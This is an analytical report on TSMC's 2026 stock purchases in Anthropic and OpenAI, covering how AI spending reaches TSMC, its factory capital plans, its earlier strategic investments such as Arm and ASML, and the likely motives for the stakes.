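The 11% estimate is imprecise because the two figures cover different products. TSMC's figure includes accelerators it made for Google, AMD and others, which raises the estimate, but excludes the networking chips and ordinary processors that Nvidia also sells to data centres, which lowers it. Still, 11% is plausible given Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia keeps 71 cents of each dollar as gross profit, the other 29 cents cover the cost of making the product, and TSMC would receive a little over a third of that.

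The earlier steps are harder to estimate because cloud companies do not publish the costs behind each contract, so the first two rows of this table are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the developer's dollar that pays for equipment | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Part of equipment spending that goes to the chip designer | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Part of the designer's revenue that goes to TSMC | 8% | 11% | 20% |
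| **TSMC's revenue from the dollar** | **1.9 cents** | **3.9 cents** | **10.4 cents** |

The best guess is about 4 cents, though it could plausibly be half or twice that. The high case holds only if all three assumptions are favourable, and its last step applies to a custom chip, whose designer may take a smaller margin than Nvidia does. Other TSMC chips in the same data centres would raise the figure. Higher memory prices would lower it, because more of the money would go to memory makers.

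OpenAI has reportedly committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres. If the same percentages applied, about $26 billion of that would become TSMC revenue over the life of the contracts, with a range of $13 billion to $69 billion. That $26 billion is about 15% of what TSMC expects to earn in 2026 alone.

A cloud company buys servers up front and recovers the cost over several years, so TSMC has usually collected its share by the time Anthropic pays this month's bill. New orders depend on how much computing the cloud companies expect to sell. If developers kept spending at the same level, cloud companies would mostly be replacing old servers, and TSMC's AI orders could fall.

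TSMC could try to take a larger share by raising its prices. Supply-chain sources quoted in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) thought TSMC had become more open about its bargaining power by October. In July, though, Wei ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold increases, saying TSMC's customers could not survive them.

### The chips each developer uses

OpenAI has run mostly on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and in October 2025 it also agreed to buy processors from AMD. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Google and Amazon developed their chips mainly for their own data centres and rent them to customers through their cloud businesses.

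| Chip | Designer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia | TSMC |
| AMD Instinct | AMD | TSMC |
| TPU | Google, with Broadcom and other partners | TSMC |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | Probably TSMC |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI, with Broadcom | TSMC, for the first version |

Trainium3's link to TSMC is the least certain. Amazon introduced it in December 2025 as a 3-nanometre chip with more than four times the computing power of its predecessor but did not name the manufacturer, as Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) pointed out. Fortune listed TSMC, Marvell and Intel as earlier suppliers of Amazon's data-centre chips. Marvell designs chips but relies on foundries to make them, which leaves TSMC and Intel. TSMC is more likely, given its large share of the market for such chips.

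"3-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. Each newer generation has a smaller number and fits more transistors into the same area or uses less power for the same work. TSMC began large-scale production of its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, but its 3-nanometre process still brought in the largest share of wafer revenue, 33%, in the third quarter of 2026.

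If Anthropic moves work from Nvidia GPUs to Google TPUs, Nvidia loses a sale to Google, but TSMC makes both chips. Asked in July about the growth of different types of AI chip, Wei said that "all of them are in TSMC" and that they use the same advanced processes. TSMC works with its customers to divide the available wafers among GPUs, custom chips and the ordinary processors (CPUs) that run alongside them.

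Samsung and Intel also run foundries that compete with TSMC, and an analyst on the July call noted that several American companies were talking to them. Wei replied that a chip designer would need an estimated five years or so to switch foundries, because it has to learn the new foundry's technology, make test chips and prepare production.

### Chips for the developers themselves

OpenAI has worked with Broadcom on its own chip, Jalapeño, for its AI data centres. TSMC makes the first version on its 3-nanometre process, according to an unnamed analyst in the Business Today article that Newtalk新聞 ran.

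The same analyst argued that OpenAI can now count as a direct customer of TSMC, but that depends on who places the orders. Broadcom commonly arranges manufacturing for the custom chips it helps design, and if it does so here, OpenAI's money still reaches TSMC through Broadcom. Either way, the money passes through fewer companies than when OpenAI rents Nvidia GPUs from a cloud company.

A custom chip can save a developer money because it avoids Nvidia's margin and leaves out features the developer does not need. In exchange, the developer has to pay for the design before it has a single working chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the design costs $1 billion and each custom chip costs $15,000, compared with $30,000 for a GPU that does the same work:

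$1 billion ÷ $15,000 saved per chip ≈ 67,000 chips

Below that number, the developer would have been better off buying GPUs. OpenAI's planned data centres are large enough to exceed it easily, but only if the chip works as well as expected. A chip that arrives a year late would have to compete with a newer GPU, and software written for Nvidia's chips must be changed to run on others.

If TSMC charged $3,000 to make either chip in this example, it would receive 10% of the price of the GPU and 20% of the price of the custom chip. TSMC would earn no more from a custom chip than from a GPU, so it would gain only if OpenAI spent the savings on more computing.

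Anthropic's best-documented chip-design work is with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, on new generations of Trainium since 2024. This lets Anthropic influence the design without paying for all of it, but Amazon owns the result and can rent it to Anthropic's competitors.

### Anthropic's dependence on a few suppliers

Using three families of chips protects Anthropic if one designer runs short of chips or raises its prices. It gives much less protection against trouble at TSMC, because TSMC probably makes all three.

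Anthropic told investors about this kind of risk before its IPO. Its preliminary SEC filing described its reliance on a handful of companies, mostly in East Asia, for chips and memory, according to Chen (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*.

Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory in large volumes: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company that makes much of its memory in Asia. An AI processor cannot be packaged without its memory, so a memory shortage can delay processors that TSMC has already made.

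Most of TSMC's production is in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes, imports nearly all its fuel and faces a military threat from China. On TSMC's April 2026 call, after events in the Middle East had disrupted energy markets, finance chief Wendell Huang told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas until at least the end of May, about six weeks away. He said the government was working on further supplies. TSMC expected no disruption in the near term and had stocks of helium and other gases used in chipmaking.

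TSMC is also building outside Taiwan. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, and by October it was considering a site in Texas. This will reduce the dependence on Taiwan only slowly. The newest chips will probably keep coming from Taiwan first, because TSMC starts each new process there, close to its research teams. Packaging in Arizona is also behind, and in January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging factory there.

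### TSMC's revenue from AI

TSMC's revenue in US dollars rose 35.9% in 2025 and has grown faster since. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $46.7 billion, up 41.2% from a year earlier, and TSMC forecast $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter. The midpoint would be about 58% higher than revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

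High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, but AI accelerators accounted for much less than that. The category also includes networking chips and processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. In 2025 it made up 58% of TSMC's revenue, while the share from AI accelerators was in the high teens. Some of the other chips also go into AI data centres, so AI's full share is between those two figures.

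In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year, on average, from 2024 to 2029. At 55% a year it would be about nine times as large after five years:

1.55⁵ ≈ 8.9

When an analyst asked for an updated figure in July, Wei called the growth "stronger and stronger and stronger" but gave no figure. In October he said the January estimate might be conservative.

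TSMC's forecasts for 2026 as a whole were also too low. It expected revenue growth of close to 30% in January, above 30% in April and slightly above 40% in July. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reported that the figure was about 44% by October. The difference between 30% and 44% is about $17 billion of revenue. The early forecasts were too low even though TSMC was looking only twelve months ahead and already had close contact with its customers. It has to forecast much further ahead to plan its factories.

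### What the board approved for factories

The $40.927 billion that TSMC's board approved on 10 November was a capital appropriation, permission to spend on factories and equipment over later quarters. EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) divided it as follows:

| Purpose | Amount | Part of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced processes | $19.442 billion | 48% |
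| Property and leased assets | $10.807 billion | 26% |
| Equipment for 2027 research and recurring needs | $6.051 billion | 15% |
| Advanced packaging, and older or specialised processes | $4.626 billion | 11% |

The board bases these sums on long-term demand forecasts and the company's plans for new technology, according to 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026). The directors vote on such spending every quarter, so the vote was routine, but the amount was about 2.7 times what they approved in November 2025.

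TSMC's earlier notices in 2026 listed approvals of $44.962 billion in February, $31.284 billion in May and $29.443 billion in August. With November's, the approvals total about $146.6 billion.

That is more than twice the $60 billion to $64 billion TSMC plans to spend in 2026, because much of the approved money will be spent in 2027 or later. A toolmaker may take an order one year, then deliver the machine and collect payment the next. TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, or $40.6 billion in all. It would need to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its range.

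TSMC's spending will probably rise again. The company spent $101 billion on factories and equipment from 2023 to 2025 and expects to spend significantly more over the following three years. In October it declined to give a figure for 2027. Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张. The average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion.

### Building for demand that does not exist yet

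A new factory takes two to three years to build, Wei said in remarks quoted by t.media. A factory that TSMC starts in late 2026 would therefore open between late 2028 and late 2029. Developing a new manufacturing technology and then producing chips with it in large numbers takes more than five years.

TSMC's 3-nanometre process shows how hard it is to plan factory capacity. TSMC does not normally add factories for a process once it has built the capacity it planned. It made an exception in 2026 because AI companies wanted more 3-nanometre chips than it could make.

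| 3-nanometre factory | Planned start of large-scale production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Until these open, TSMC is getting more out of its existing factories by converting some 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and moving work between production lines. In October Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and customers were still raising their requests, so it was impossible to tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

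TSMC's packaging capacity was also so tight that it limited customers' growth, Wei said in July. Demand for its CoWoS packaging has been growing by about 80% a year, t.media reported, and TSMC was trying to triple its capacity. Wei even welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, EMIB-T. If Intel packages more chips, TSMC can sell more wafers, which make up most of its business.

If TSMC underestimates demand and builds too little, it loses sales and gives its customers a reason to try Samsung or Intel. If it builds too much, it still has to pay for the factory. For example, a hypothetical $20 billion factory, with the cost spread evenly over five years, would add $4 billion a year to TSMC's costs whether it was full or empty. If orders filled only half of it, the factory cost per chip would be twice as high as at full capacity.

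TSMC starts with forecasts from the chip designers it supplies, and now plans with them two to three years in advance. Adding up the forecasts would give too high a total, because rival designers can count the same order. Wei said on the July call that each customer tries to tell the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If a cloud company plans to buy one million AI processors, for example, and Nvidia and AMD each expect to win 70% of the order, together they would ask TSMC for 1.4 million processors. At least 400,000 of those would have no buyer.

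TSMC therefore also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies, some of which now contact TSMC directly to ask for capacity. It checks on the progress of data centres, including their locations, buildings and server racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. This helps with the next year or two but is less useful for 2029, because the data centres for that year may not have sites yet.

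Wei expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether it would dip before then. Even a short dip could leave TSMC with underused factories that it had started building during the boom. Demand depends heavily on whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can keep paying for more computing, and TSMC usually sees their plans only through orders from cloud companies and chip designers. An industry veteran quoted by Newtalk新聞 thought that owning stock in the two developers could give TSMC a clearer view of those plans.

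## TSMC's earlier investments and its new investment company

TSMC had been buying stakes in other companies for about 25 years before it bought Anthropic stock. Those companies held different places in the supply chain. TSMC buys machines and materials from suppliers and makes chips for customers such as Nvidia, whose own customers include cloud companies and AI developers.

### Stakes in suppliers

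TSMC's largest known stake in a supplier was in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print circuits onto wafers. In August 2012 TSMC agreed to pay €838 million for 5% of the company and to put another €276 million into ASML's research over five years. Intel and Samsung joined the same programme.

The three chipmakers wanted ASML to speed up work on equipment for wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300, which would yield more chips each. They also wanted faster work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print finer patterns.

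Only the research money paid for that work, because ASML passed the money from the share sale on to its other shareholders. The new shares normally carried no voting rights, and TSMC sold its stake in 2015 at a large profit. The industry gave up on the bigger wafers, but EUV worked, and TSMC began large-scale production with it in 2019. TSMC could not make its most advanced chips today without EUV machines, so the technology has almost certainly been worth more to it than the profit on the shares.

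TSMC invested in another equipment maker in 2023. Its board approved up to $432.8 million for about 10% of IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian supplier controlled by Intel, which runs a competing foundry. IMS makes machines that draw masks, the master patterns from which a lithography machine prints each layer of a chip.

### Venture funds and possible customers

TSMC has invested in start-ups mainly through VentureTech Alliance, which dates from 2001. IO+'s *TSMC sets up $500 million fund to back the chip ecosystem* (2026) put VentureTech's fund at about $165 million and named SiMa.ai, Ethernovia and Ayar Labs among the companies it had backed. SiMa.ai designs AI chips for robots and other machines, and Ethernovia designs networking chips for vehicles. Both need a foundry to make their chips.

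Ayar Labs makes optical links for AI data centres. Processors usually exchange data as electrical signals through copper, which uses more power as the distance or speed increases. Ayar Labs puts a small optical chip in the same package as the processor and sends the data as light. Newtalk新聞 described the company as a unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion. Neither account gave the size of TSMC's stake.

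An older example is Monolithic Power Systems (MPS), which designs chips that control electrical power. By 2008 a fund under TSMC's investment subsidiary held a stake in MPS, according to 吳金榮, the industry veteran Newtalk新聞 quoted. MPS was also developing chips with Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry affiliated with TSMC.

MPS started early on power modules for graphics processors, and they became a large business. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs 1,250 amperes, which the module has to deliver steadily from a much higher supply voltage. In the third quarter of 2026, MPS's revenue was $1.2 billion, up 63% from a year earlier. This growth shows TSMC had picked a good company, but not how much TSMC made from the stake, because 吳金榮 gave neither the cost nor any sale price.

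吳金榮 said the general strategy is to find potential customers early. A start-up that designs its first chip for TSMC's processes will find it expensive to move to another foundry later, and its orders will increase if it grows.

In 2021 TSMC set up a fund of about $200 million to help start-ups use its advanced processes, which are hard for small companies to afford. A full set of masks for an advanced chip can cost more than $10 million, and a start-up has to pay for it before it knows whether the chip will sell. If the first version has a serious fault, the start-up may need to replace some of the masks and wait months for new chips.

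Kevin Zhang, the TSMC executive who also explained the two AI purchases, told Nikkei Asia that the 2021 fund's returns were "exceptional". *AI: TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In* (Michael Parekh, 2026) summarises the interview but gives no figure for the returns. Venture funds often count gains on shares they have not sold, valuing them at the price in the start-up's latest funding round, so Zhang could have meant cash received or an estimated gain.

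The $165 million that IO+ attributed to VentureTech may be the same money as the 2021 fund or may come from an earlier one, so adding it to the 2021 figure could count some money twice.

### The Arm investment

TSMC's purchase of shares in Arm is the closest precedent for the Anthropic deal. Arm designs the basic architecture of processors and licenses it to companies such as Apple and Nvidia, which build their own chips around it. When TSMC invested, Arm mostly sold designs rather than chips, so it supplied TSMC's customers. It also worked with TSMC to make sure its designs suited TSMC's manufacturing processes.

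Arm listed on Nasdaq in September 2023, and several large chip companies agreed in advance to buy shares. A week before the listing, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told reporters that Arm was important to TSMC's technology and its customers. "We want it to be successful. We want it to be healthy," he said (Taipei Times, 2023). TSMC's board then approved buying up to $100 million of Arm shares at the IPO price, the same kind of formula it later used for Anthropic.

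At $51 a share, TSMC got about 1.96 million shares, or roughly 0.2% of Arm. It sold them in two parts:

| | Shares | Price per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, September 2023 | about 1.96 million | $51.00 | about $100 million |
| Sold, February 2024 | 850,000 | about $120 | about $102 million |
| Sold, April 2026 | about 1.11 million | $207.65 | about $231 million |

TSMC received about $333 million in all, a profit of about $233 million. The first sale, of 850,000 shares, recovered the whole cost of the investment. At the April 2026 price, those shares would have brought in about $176 million, or $74 million more.

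TSMC Partners, the subsidiary that later bought the Anthropic stock, made the April sale. Lee, writing for Reuters, reported that it added $174 million to TSMC's retained earnings, the profits a company has kept over the years. That matches the gain on the shares:

1.11 million × ($207.65 − $51) ≈ $174 million

TSMC probably recorded this gain directly in retained earnings, without counting it in the quarter's profit. Accounting rules let companies treat some long-term shareholdings that way. If TSMC does the same with Anthropic, even a large gain on that stake would not raise its reported profit.

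TSMC said it had bought the Arm shares to strengthen ties with customers across chip design and manufacturing, according to DIGITIMES. Analysts cited by DIGITIMES thought TSMC sold its remaining shares to distance itself from Arm, which had begun to offer its own processor and compete with some of TSMC's biggest customers. TSMC's filing described the sale only as the disposal of an equity investment. A simpler explanation is that TSMC took its profit after the shares had quadrupled, as it had begun to do two years earlier.

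### Whether the AI purchases were a first

Several Taiwanese reports described the November 2026 purchases as a new kind of investment for TSMC. 三立新聞網's *台積電入手OpenAI特別股 利空還是利多？* called them the company's first strategic move into AI models and the demand side of computing power. 林 wrote that TSMC's earlier strategic investments had mostly stayed within the physical chip supply chain.

The known cases support this:

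| Company | Amount | Position relative to TSMC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS (by 2008) | Not published | Chip designer, possible customer | Return not published |
| ASML (2012) | €838 million, plus €276 million for research | Supplier | Sold in 2015 at a profit |
| Ayar Labs | Not published | Chip start-up, possible customer | Return not published |
| Arm (2023) | About $100 million | Supplier to TSMC's customers | Sold for about $333 million |
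| IMS (2023) | Up to $432.8 million | Supplier | Return not published |
| Anthropic (2026) | $500 million | Customer's customer | Still held at the last report |
| OpenAI (approved 2026) | Up to $500 million | Customer's customer, possibly now a customer | No purchase reported by 20 November |

Every company in the table before 2026 helps make chips, designs them, or supplies designs to chip designers. Anthropic mainly uses chips that other companies design.

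These are only the investments named in press reports and company announcements. TSMC's venture funds have backed start-ups for 25 years, and may well have backed one that used chips but didn't design them. So the safer claim is that Anthropic is TSMC's first large, publicly known investment in a customer's customer.

OpenAI is harder to classify because it may already be a direct customer through Jalapeño, the chip it developed with Broadcom. Parekh noted that Anthropic is also designing its own chips. If TSMC makes them, the Anthropic purchase will more closely resemble its earlier investments in future customers, although TSMC has paid far more for it than its venture funds could have.

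### The new investment company

On 10 November 2026, the board also approved up to $500 million to set up an investment company. The company's purpose, according to the resolution, is "strategic investments in the semiconductor industry and related ecosystem". IO+ noted the next day that TSMC did not name any companies it planned to invest in or say how quickly it would spend the money.

Zhang told Nikkei Asia it was time to "formalize" TSMC's investing, which had until then gone through venture funds, TSMC Partners and separate board decisions on deals such as Arm. A dedicated company could have its own staff and money. Its managers could probably approve small investments without asking the full board, though TSMC has not described how the company will make decisions.

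Zhang also wanted the company to find start-ups that could become very large. Zhang pointed out that Nvidia was once a start-up that used TSMC's factories, and said TSMC wanted to back the next Nvidia as well as the current one. DIGITIMES's *張曉強：台積設5億美元基金挖掘下一個晶片大廠 押注AI基建正循環* (2026) likewise described the plan as a fund for start-ups that could become the next Nvidia or Broadcom. This aim comes from the interview, and the board's resolution does not mention start-ups.

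TSMC could profit from such a company both as a shareholder and as its chip supplier. Suppose TSMC pays $20 million for 10% of a start-up that is later worth $20 billion and orders $2 billion of chips a year. The stake would then be worth $2 billion, assuming the start-up had issued no new shares. At TSMC's recent gross margin of about 66%, the orders would bring in about $1.3 billion of gross profit a year.

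TSMC would earn that manufacturing profit without owning any shares, as long as the start-up chose its factories. The investment affects that profit only if the money helps the start-up survive or makes it more likely to choose TSMC over Samsung or Intel. Nearly every company designing advanced chips already wants to use TSMC, so the money is probably more useful for helping start-ups survive. TSMC has already supported close to 1,000 start-up customers by giving them access to its factories and design tools, IO+ reported.

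Zhang said the new company would also invest in TSMC's suppliers of equipment, chemicals and other materials. A small supplier may be the only maker of something TSMC needs but be unable to afford a larger factory. If TSMC paid for part of the expansion, it could remove a shortage that might otherwise hold up much more expensive equipment.

Parekh wrote that TSMC had not invested in suppliers before. If this covers all of TSMC's investments, it is wrong, because TSMC had bought a stake in ASML. The board's approval of the IMS purchase is further evidence against it. Zhang may have been talking only about the venture funds, which have mostly looked for possible customers. For those funds, investing in suppliers could be new.

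If TSMC backs a start-up that becomes "the next Nvidia" in AI processors, existing customers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom might worry that TSMC would favour a competitor it partly owns when dividing up its limited capacity. IO+ pointed out that TSMC built its reputation on neutrality, which included not investing heavily in chip designers. Small stakes in many start-ups would probably cause less concern than a large stake in one.

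### How it differs from the two direct purchases

TSMC's board chose to invest in Anthropic and OpenAI, and set the type of stock and a limit for each. It approved a sum of money and a broad purpose for the investment company, and left the choice of investments for later.

When TSMC Partners bought Anthropic shares, $500 million left the TSMC group. If TSMC puts $500 million into a new wholly owned subsidiary, the money stays in the group until the subsidiary invests it, so news that TSMC has set up the company would not mean that any start-up or supplier had received money.

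TSMC could also have much more influence over a start-up than over Anthropic. Its $500 million investment in Anthropic bought less than 0.05% of the company, with no votes. The same amount would fund 25 investments of $20 million, each enough to buy 10% of a start-up worth $200 million. An investor with a 10% stake can often negotiate a board seat or regular private reports.

Stakes in start-ups are riskier and harder to sell than the Anthropic shares. Many start-ups fail, and a fund's returns usually depend on a few large successes that may take ten years.

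### Where the $1.7 billion figure comes from

Some commentators put TSMC's total commitment at up to $1.7 billion. That adds the fund from 2021 to the three approvals of November 2026:

| Part | Amount | What TSMC had done |
|---|---|---|
| Fund for start-ups, 2021 | about $200 million | Set up and investing; amount spent not published |
| Anthropic | up to $500 million | Bought shares for $499,999,968 |
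| OpenAI | up to $500 million | Approved; no purchase reported by 20 November |
| New investment company | up to $500 million | Approved; no investments announced |
| **Total** | **up to $1.7 billion** | |

黃 counted only the three new approvals and got $1.5 billion, which is the better figure for what the board decided in November. The Anthropic stock purchase is the only part of the total for which TSMC has published the exact amount it spent.

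AiSeek's *TSMC plans $500 million fund, extending investments to upstream partners* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, appears to describe one $500 million entity as two, a fund and an investment firm. Counting both would bring the total to $2.2 billion, but AiSeek also gave a total of $1.7 billion.

The total excludes TSMC's investments in ASML, IMS and Arm. Parekh calculated that it equals about 4% of the roughly $40.9 billion the board approved for factories and equipment on the same day. Without the 2021 fund, the three new approvals equal about 3.7%. TSMC has not ruled out investing more.

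## Why TSMC bought in and what the stakes give it

TSMC has said little publicly about why it wanted stock in Anthropic and OpenAI. Its resolutions of 10 November listed the types of stock and the spending limits but gave no purpose for either purchase. Kevin Zhang gave a reason later that week, and analysts have offered several others.

### Zhang's explanation

Zhang told Nikkei Asia that the two stakes were part of a "reinforcing loop" to build "a richer and healthier and hopefully a bigger ecosystem", in an excerpt that Parekh published. The ecosystem is the whole group of companies that design, make, rent out and use AI chips. The excerpt does not spell out the loop, but it would presumably run like this:

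1. AI developers with enough money rent more computing power.
2. Cloud companies and chip designers order more chips, and TSMC makes them.
3. TSMC uses its profits to build more factories, so developers can get more chips.
4. The developers train better models, win more customers and can afford more computing.

TSMC's stock purchases give OpenAI and Anthropic more money to spend on computing, which supports demand for the chips TSMC makes. If the developers run short of money, cloud companies order fewer chips and TSMC is left with unused factory capacity. TSMC therefore has a reason to want both developers in good financial health, even if it never profits from their shares. Mark Liu gave much the same reason for buying into Arm in 2023.

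Zhang is a senior executive, so this explanation is the best available evidence of how TSMC sees the purchases. But it is hard to test, because almost any investment in AI would fit it. It would be less convincing if TSMC sold its Anthropic shares as soon as the resale rules allowed, or never bought the OpenAI stock even though OpenAI was still seeking investment.

Parekh connected the purchases with the departure of Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who had made the company a major source of money for AI companies, and described TSMC as one of the first to fill the resulting gap. Huang's departure probably did not cause the purchases, because Anthropic had already named TSMC as a buyer on 10 November, early in the week that he left, and Nvidia still invested 20 times as much as TSMC.

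### What $1 billion amounts to

Most outside explanations hold only if $1 billion is enough to have the effect they describe. 吳金榮 (Wu Chin-jung), an industry veteran quoted by Newtalk新聞, estimated that TSMC's profit after tax could approach $90 billion in 2026 and said that $1 billion was not much of a burden. At that rate, TSMC would earn $1 billion in about four days.

The table compares TSMC's investment with other sums, using the full $1 billion in the first four rows and the $500 million limit for each developer in the last two. The balance-sheet figures come from TSMC's annual report for 2025 and are converted at about NT$31 to the dollar.

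| Compared with | Size | TSMC's money as a part of it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2026 profit (estimate) | nearly $90 billion | 1.1% |
| TSMC's planned spending on factories and equipment in 2026 | $60–64 billion | about 1.6% |
| TSMC's total assets, end of 2025 | about $250 billion | 0.4% |
| TSMC's long-term investments, end of 2025 | about $5.5 billion | 18% |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.06% |
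| OpenAI's reported commitments for chips and data centres | more than $665 billion | less than 0.08% |

At the same meeting, the board approved a quarterly dividend of NT$9 a share, which will cost TSMC roughly $7.5 billion, more than seven times the limit on the two purchases. The stakes look large only compared with TSMC's other long-term investments, because TSMC puts most of its money into its own factories.

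The sum is just as small for the developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its costs were therefore about $17.6 billion, or $191 million a day, so TSMC's $500 million would cover less than three days of them.

### Helping the developers pay for data centres

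石立康 (Shih Li-kang), a research manager at Taiwan's government-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute, told Business Today that TSMC, Nvidia and cloud companies such as Google all need Anthropic and OpenAI to succeed. Shih said they should help the two developers raise at least two years of operating money, enough to finish their data centres and pay what they owe for computing. If the developers got through that period, they could earn steady profits and keep paying for research.

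Shih also said the best outcome for TSMC would be for Anthropic and OpenAI to pull ahead of their Chinese competitors, with one leading among businesses and the other among individual users. Amazon and Google would then keep their strong position in cloud computing, and the companies that design chips for them would keep sending orders to TSMC.

TSMC loses business to Chinese competition when work moves to chips from another foundry, or when cheaper models reduce the total amount of computing that customers buy. But if a company runs a Chinese model on Nvidia GPUs in an Amazon data centre, TSMC still made the chips.

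The list of buyers in Anthropic's private placement is the strongest support for Shih's explanation. Seven companies with a business interest in AI computing together invested $26 billion, and TSMC's money could be its contribution to a shared effort.

Anthropic, however, would almost certainly have raised enough money without TSMC. It reported at the closing of its IPO that it had received about $91.6 billion from the offering.

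The explanation fits OpenAI better. On 2 December OpenAI was still trying to raise the last $9 billion or so of its $20 billion round. TSMC's $500 million would cover nearly 6% of that gap, and its well-known name might encourage other investors.

TSMC could also treat such a purchase as insurance. Suppose that the collapse of a large developer would cost TSMC $10 billion in profit. Even if the shares turned out to be worthless, spending $500 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a collapse by five percentage points:

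5% × $10 billion = $500 million

TSMC's money could not have made that much difference to Anthropic. It could conceivably do so at OpenAI, but only if the funding round is close to failing or if TSMC's decision leads other investors to put in much more than TSMC does.

### Seeing demand sooner

Wu thought the stakes could help TSMC understand the end market. Investment analysts cited by 三立新聞網 called this the core purpose. They expected TSMC to learn how the computing needed to train and run models is changing, and to use that knowledge to plan factories and advanced packaging.

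TSMC needs the information because it has to plan factories years before they open. If developers shifted spending from training to answering customers' questions, for example, they might want different chips with different amounts of memory.

Owning shares may not give TSMC much information. Anthropic is now a listed company, and US rules generally bar it from giving important unpublished information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. Without such an agreement, TSMC gets the same quarterly reports as any other shareholder.

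TSMC could sign a confidentiality agreement with Anthropic without owning any shares. Anthropic already has a reason to share its demand forecasts, because TSMC is more likely to have the capacity if it expects the demand. A stake might still help informally by giving senior people at the two companies more reason to meet.

Private companies like OpenAI often promise regular financial reports to their larger investors. They usually set a minimum holding for this, and an investor with about 0.04% of OpenAI might not reach it. Financial reports would also be less useful to TSMC than OpenAI's forecast of how many chips it will need in 2029.

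A regular planning meeting between TSMC and either developer, or an agreement to share forecasts, would support this explanation. The explanation would be less likely if TSMC still relied on cloud companies for its forecasts in a few years.

### Ties with developers that design chips

AI developers are also becoming chip customers. 서울신문's *TSMC ‘AI 생태계’ 참전… 오픈AI·앤트로픽에 10억 달러 투자* (2026) cited, as background to TSMC's purchase of the stakes, the spread of in-house chips and a wish to depend less on Nvidia. A BusinessKorea article carried by Design & Reuse described the investments as a way to strengthen relationships with future customers.

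OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best evidence for this. TSMC makes the first version, and OpenAI will have to choose a foundry for later ones. Anthropic is at an earlier stage in developing its own chips, so it may not have settled on a foundry yet.

However, TSMC won the Jalapeño work before it owned any OpenAI stock, and nearly every other designer of advanced AI chips already uses TSMC. They choose it for its manufacturing technology, and changing foundries takes years. A stake would affect a designer's choice only if another foundry's offer were almost as good.

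OpenAI is also keeping Samsung as an option. The two companies expanded their work on AI chips and memory in September 2026, two months before TSMC's board voted, according to *Neue Allianz im Chipgeschäft* (2026). Samsung makes high-bandwidth memory and runs a foundry, so OpenAI has good reason to work with it whatever TSMC does.

The price of the stock also limits how much loyalty TSMC can expect. A company that sells shares at a fair price owes the buyer no favour, because the shares are worth as much as the money it receives. Anthropic could have sold the same shares to other investors at $83. OpenAI might be more grateful, because it has had trouble finding buyers.

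Even then, a large chip order would involve much more money than TSMC's investment. If OpenAI planned to spend $10 billion on chips and another foundry charged 5% less than TSMC, OpenAI would save $500 million by switching, as much as TSMC is allowed to invest in it. OpenAI could also keep TSMC's investment.

TSMC's dealings with Nvidia show how much more influence orders can have. TSMC recently began drawing up plans to make a type of advanced memory chip at the request of Nvidia, its biggest customer, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quoted. Making these chips would be a new business for TSMC.

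This explanation will be easier to judge when OpenAI and Anthropic choose foundries for their next chips. If either company chooses Samsung or Intel, that would show that TSMC's stake had not secured its loyalty. Choosing TSMC would be weak evidence that the stake mattered, because TSMC would probably win most of their orders anyway.

### A financial return

TSMC may have bought the shares simply because it expects them to rise. *TSMC investiert* (2026) reports that the company wanted to profit more from the AI boom and broaden its business. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) described the purchases as a sign of confidence in the industry's long-term growth.

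TSMC more than tripled its money on Arm, and by 4 December it had a paper profit of about $225 million on Anthropic. The private placement also gave it an advantage over most public buyers, because banks often give investors fewer shares than they ordered in a popular IPO. TSMC got its full $500 million of stock at $83 a share, and the public shares opened at $111.50.

These gains are still very small for TSMC. The $225 million is less than one day of its estimated 2026 profit. If both stakes reached $500 million and then doubled, TSMC would gain $1 billion, about 1% of a year's profit.

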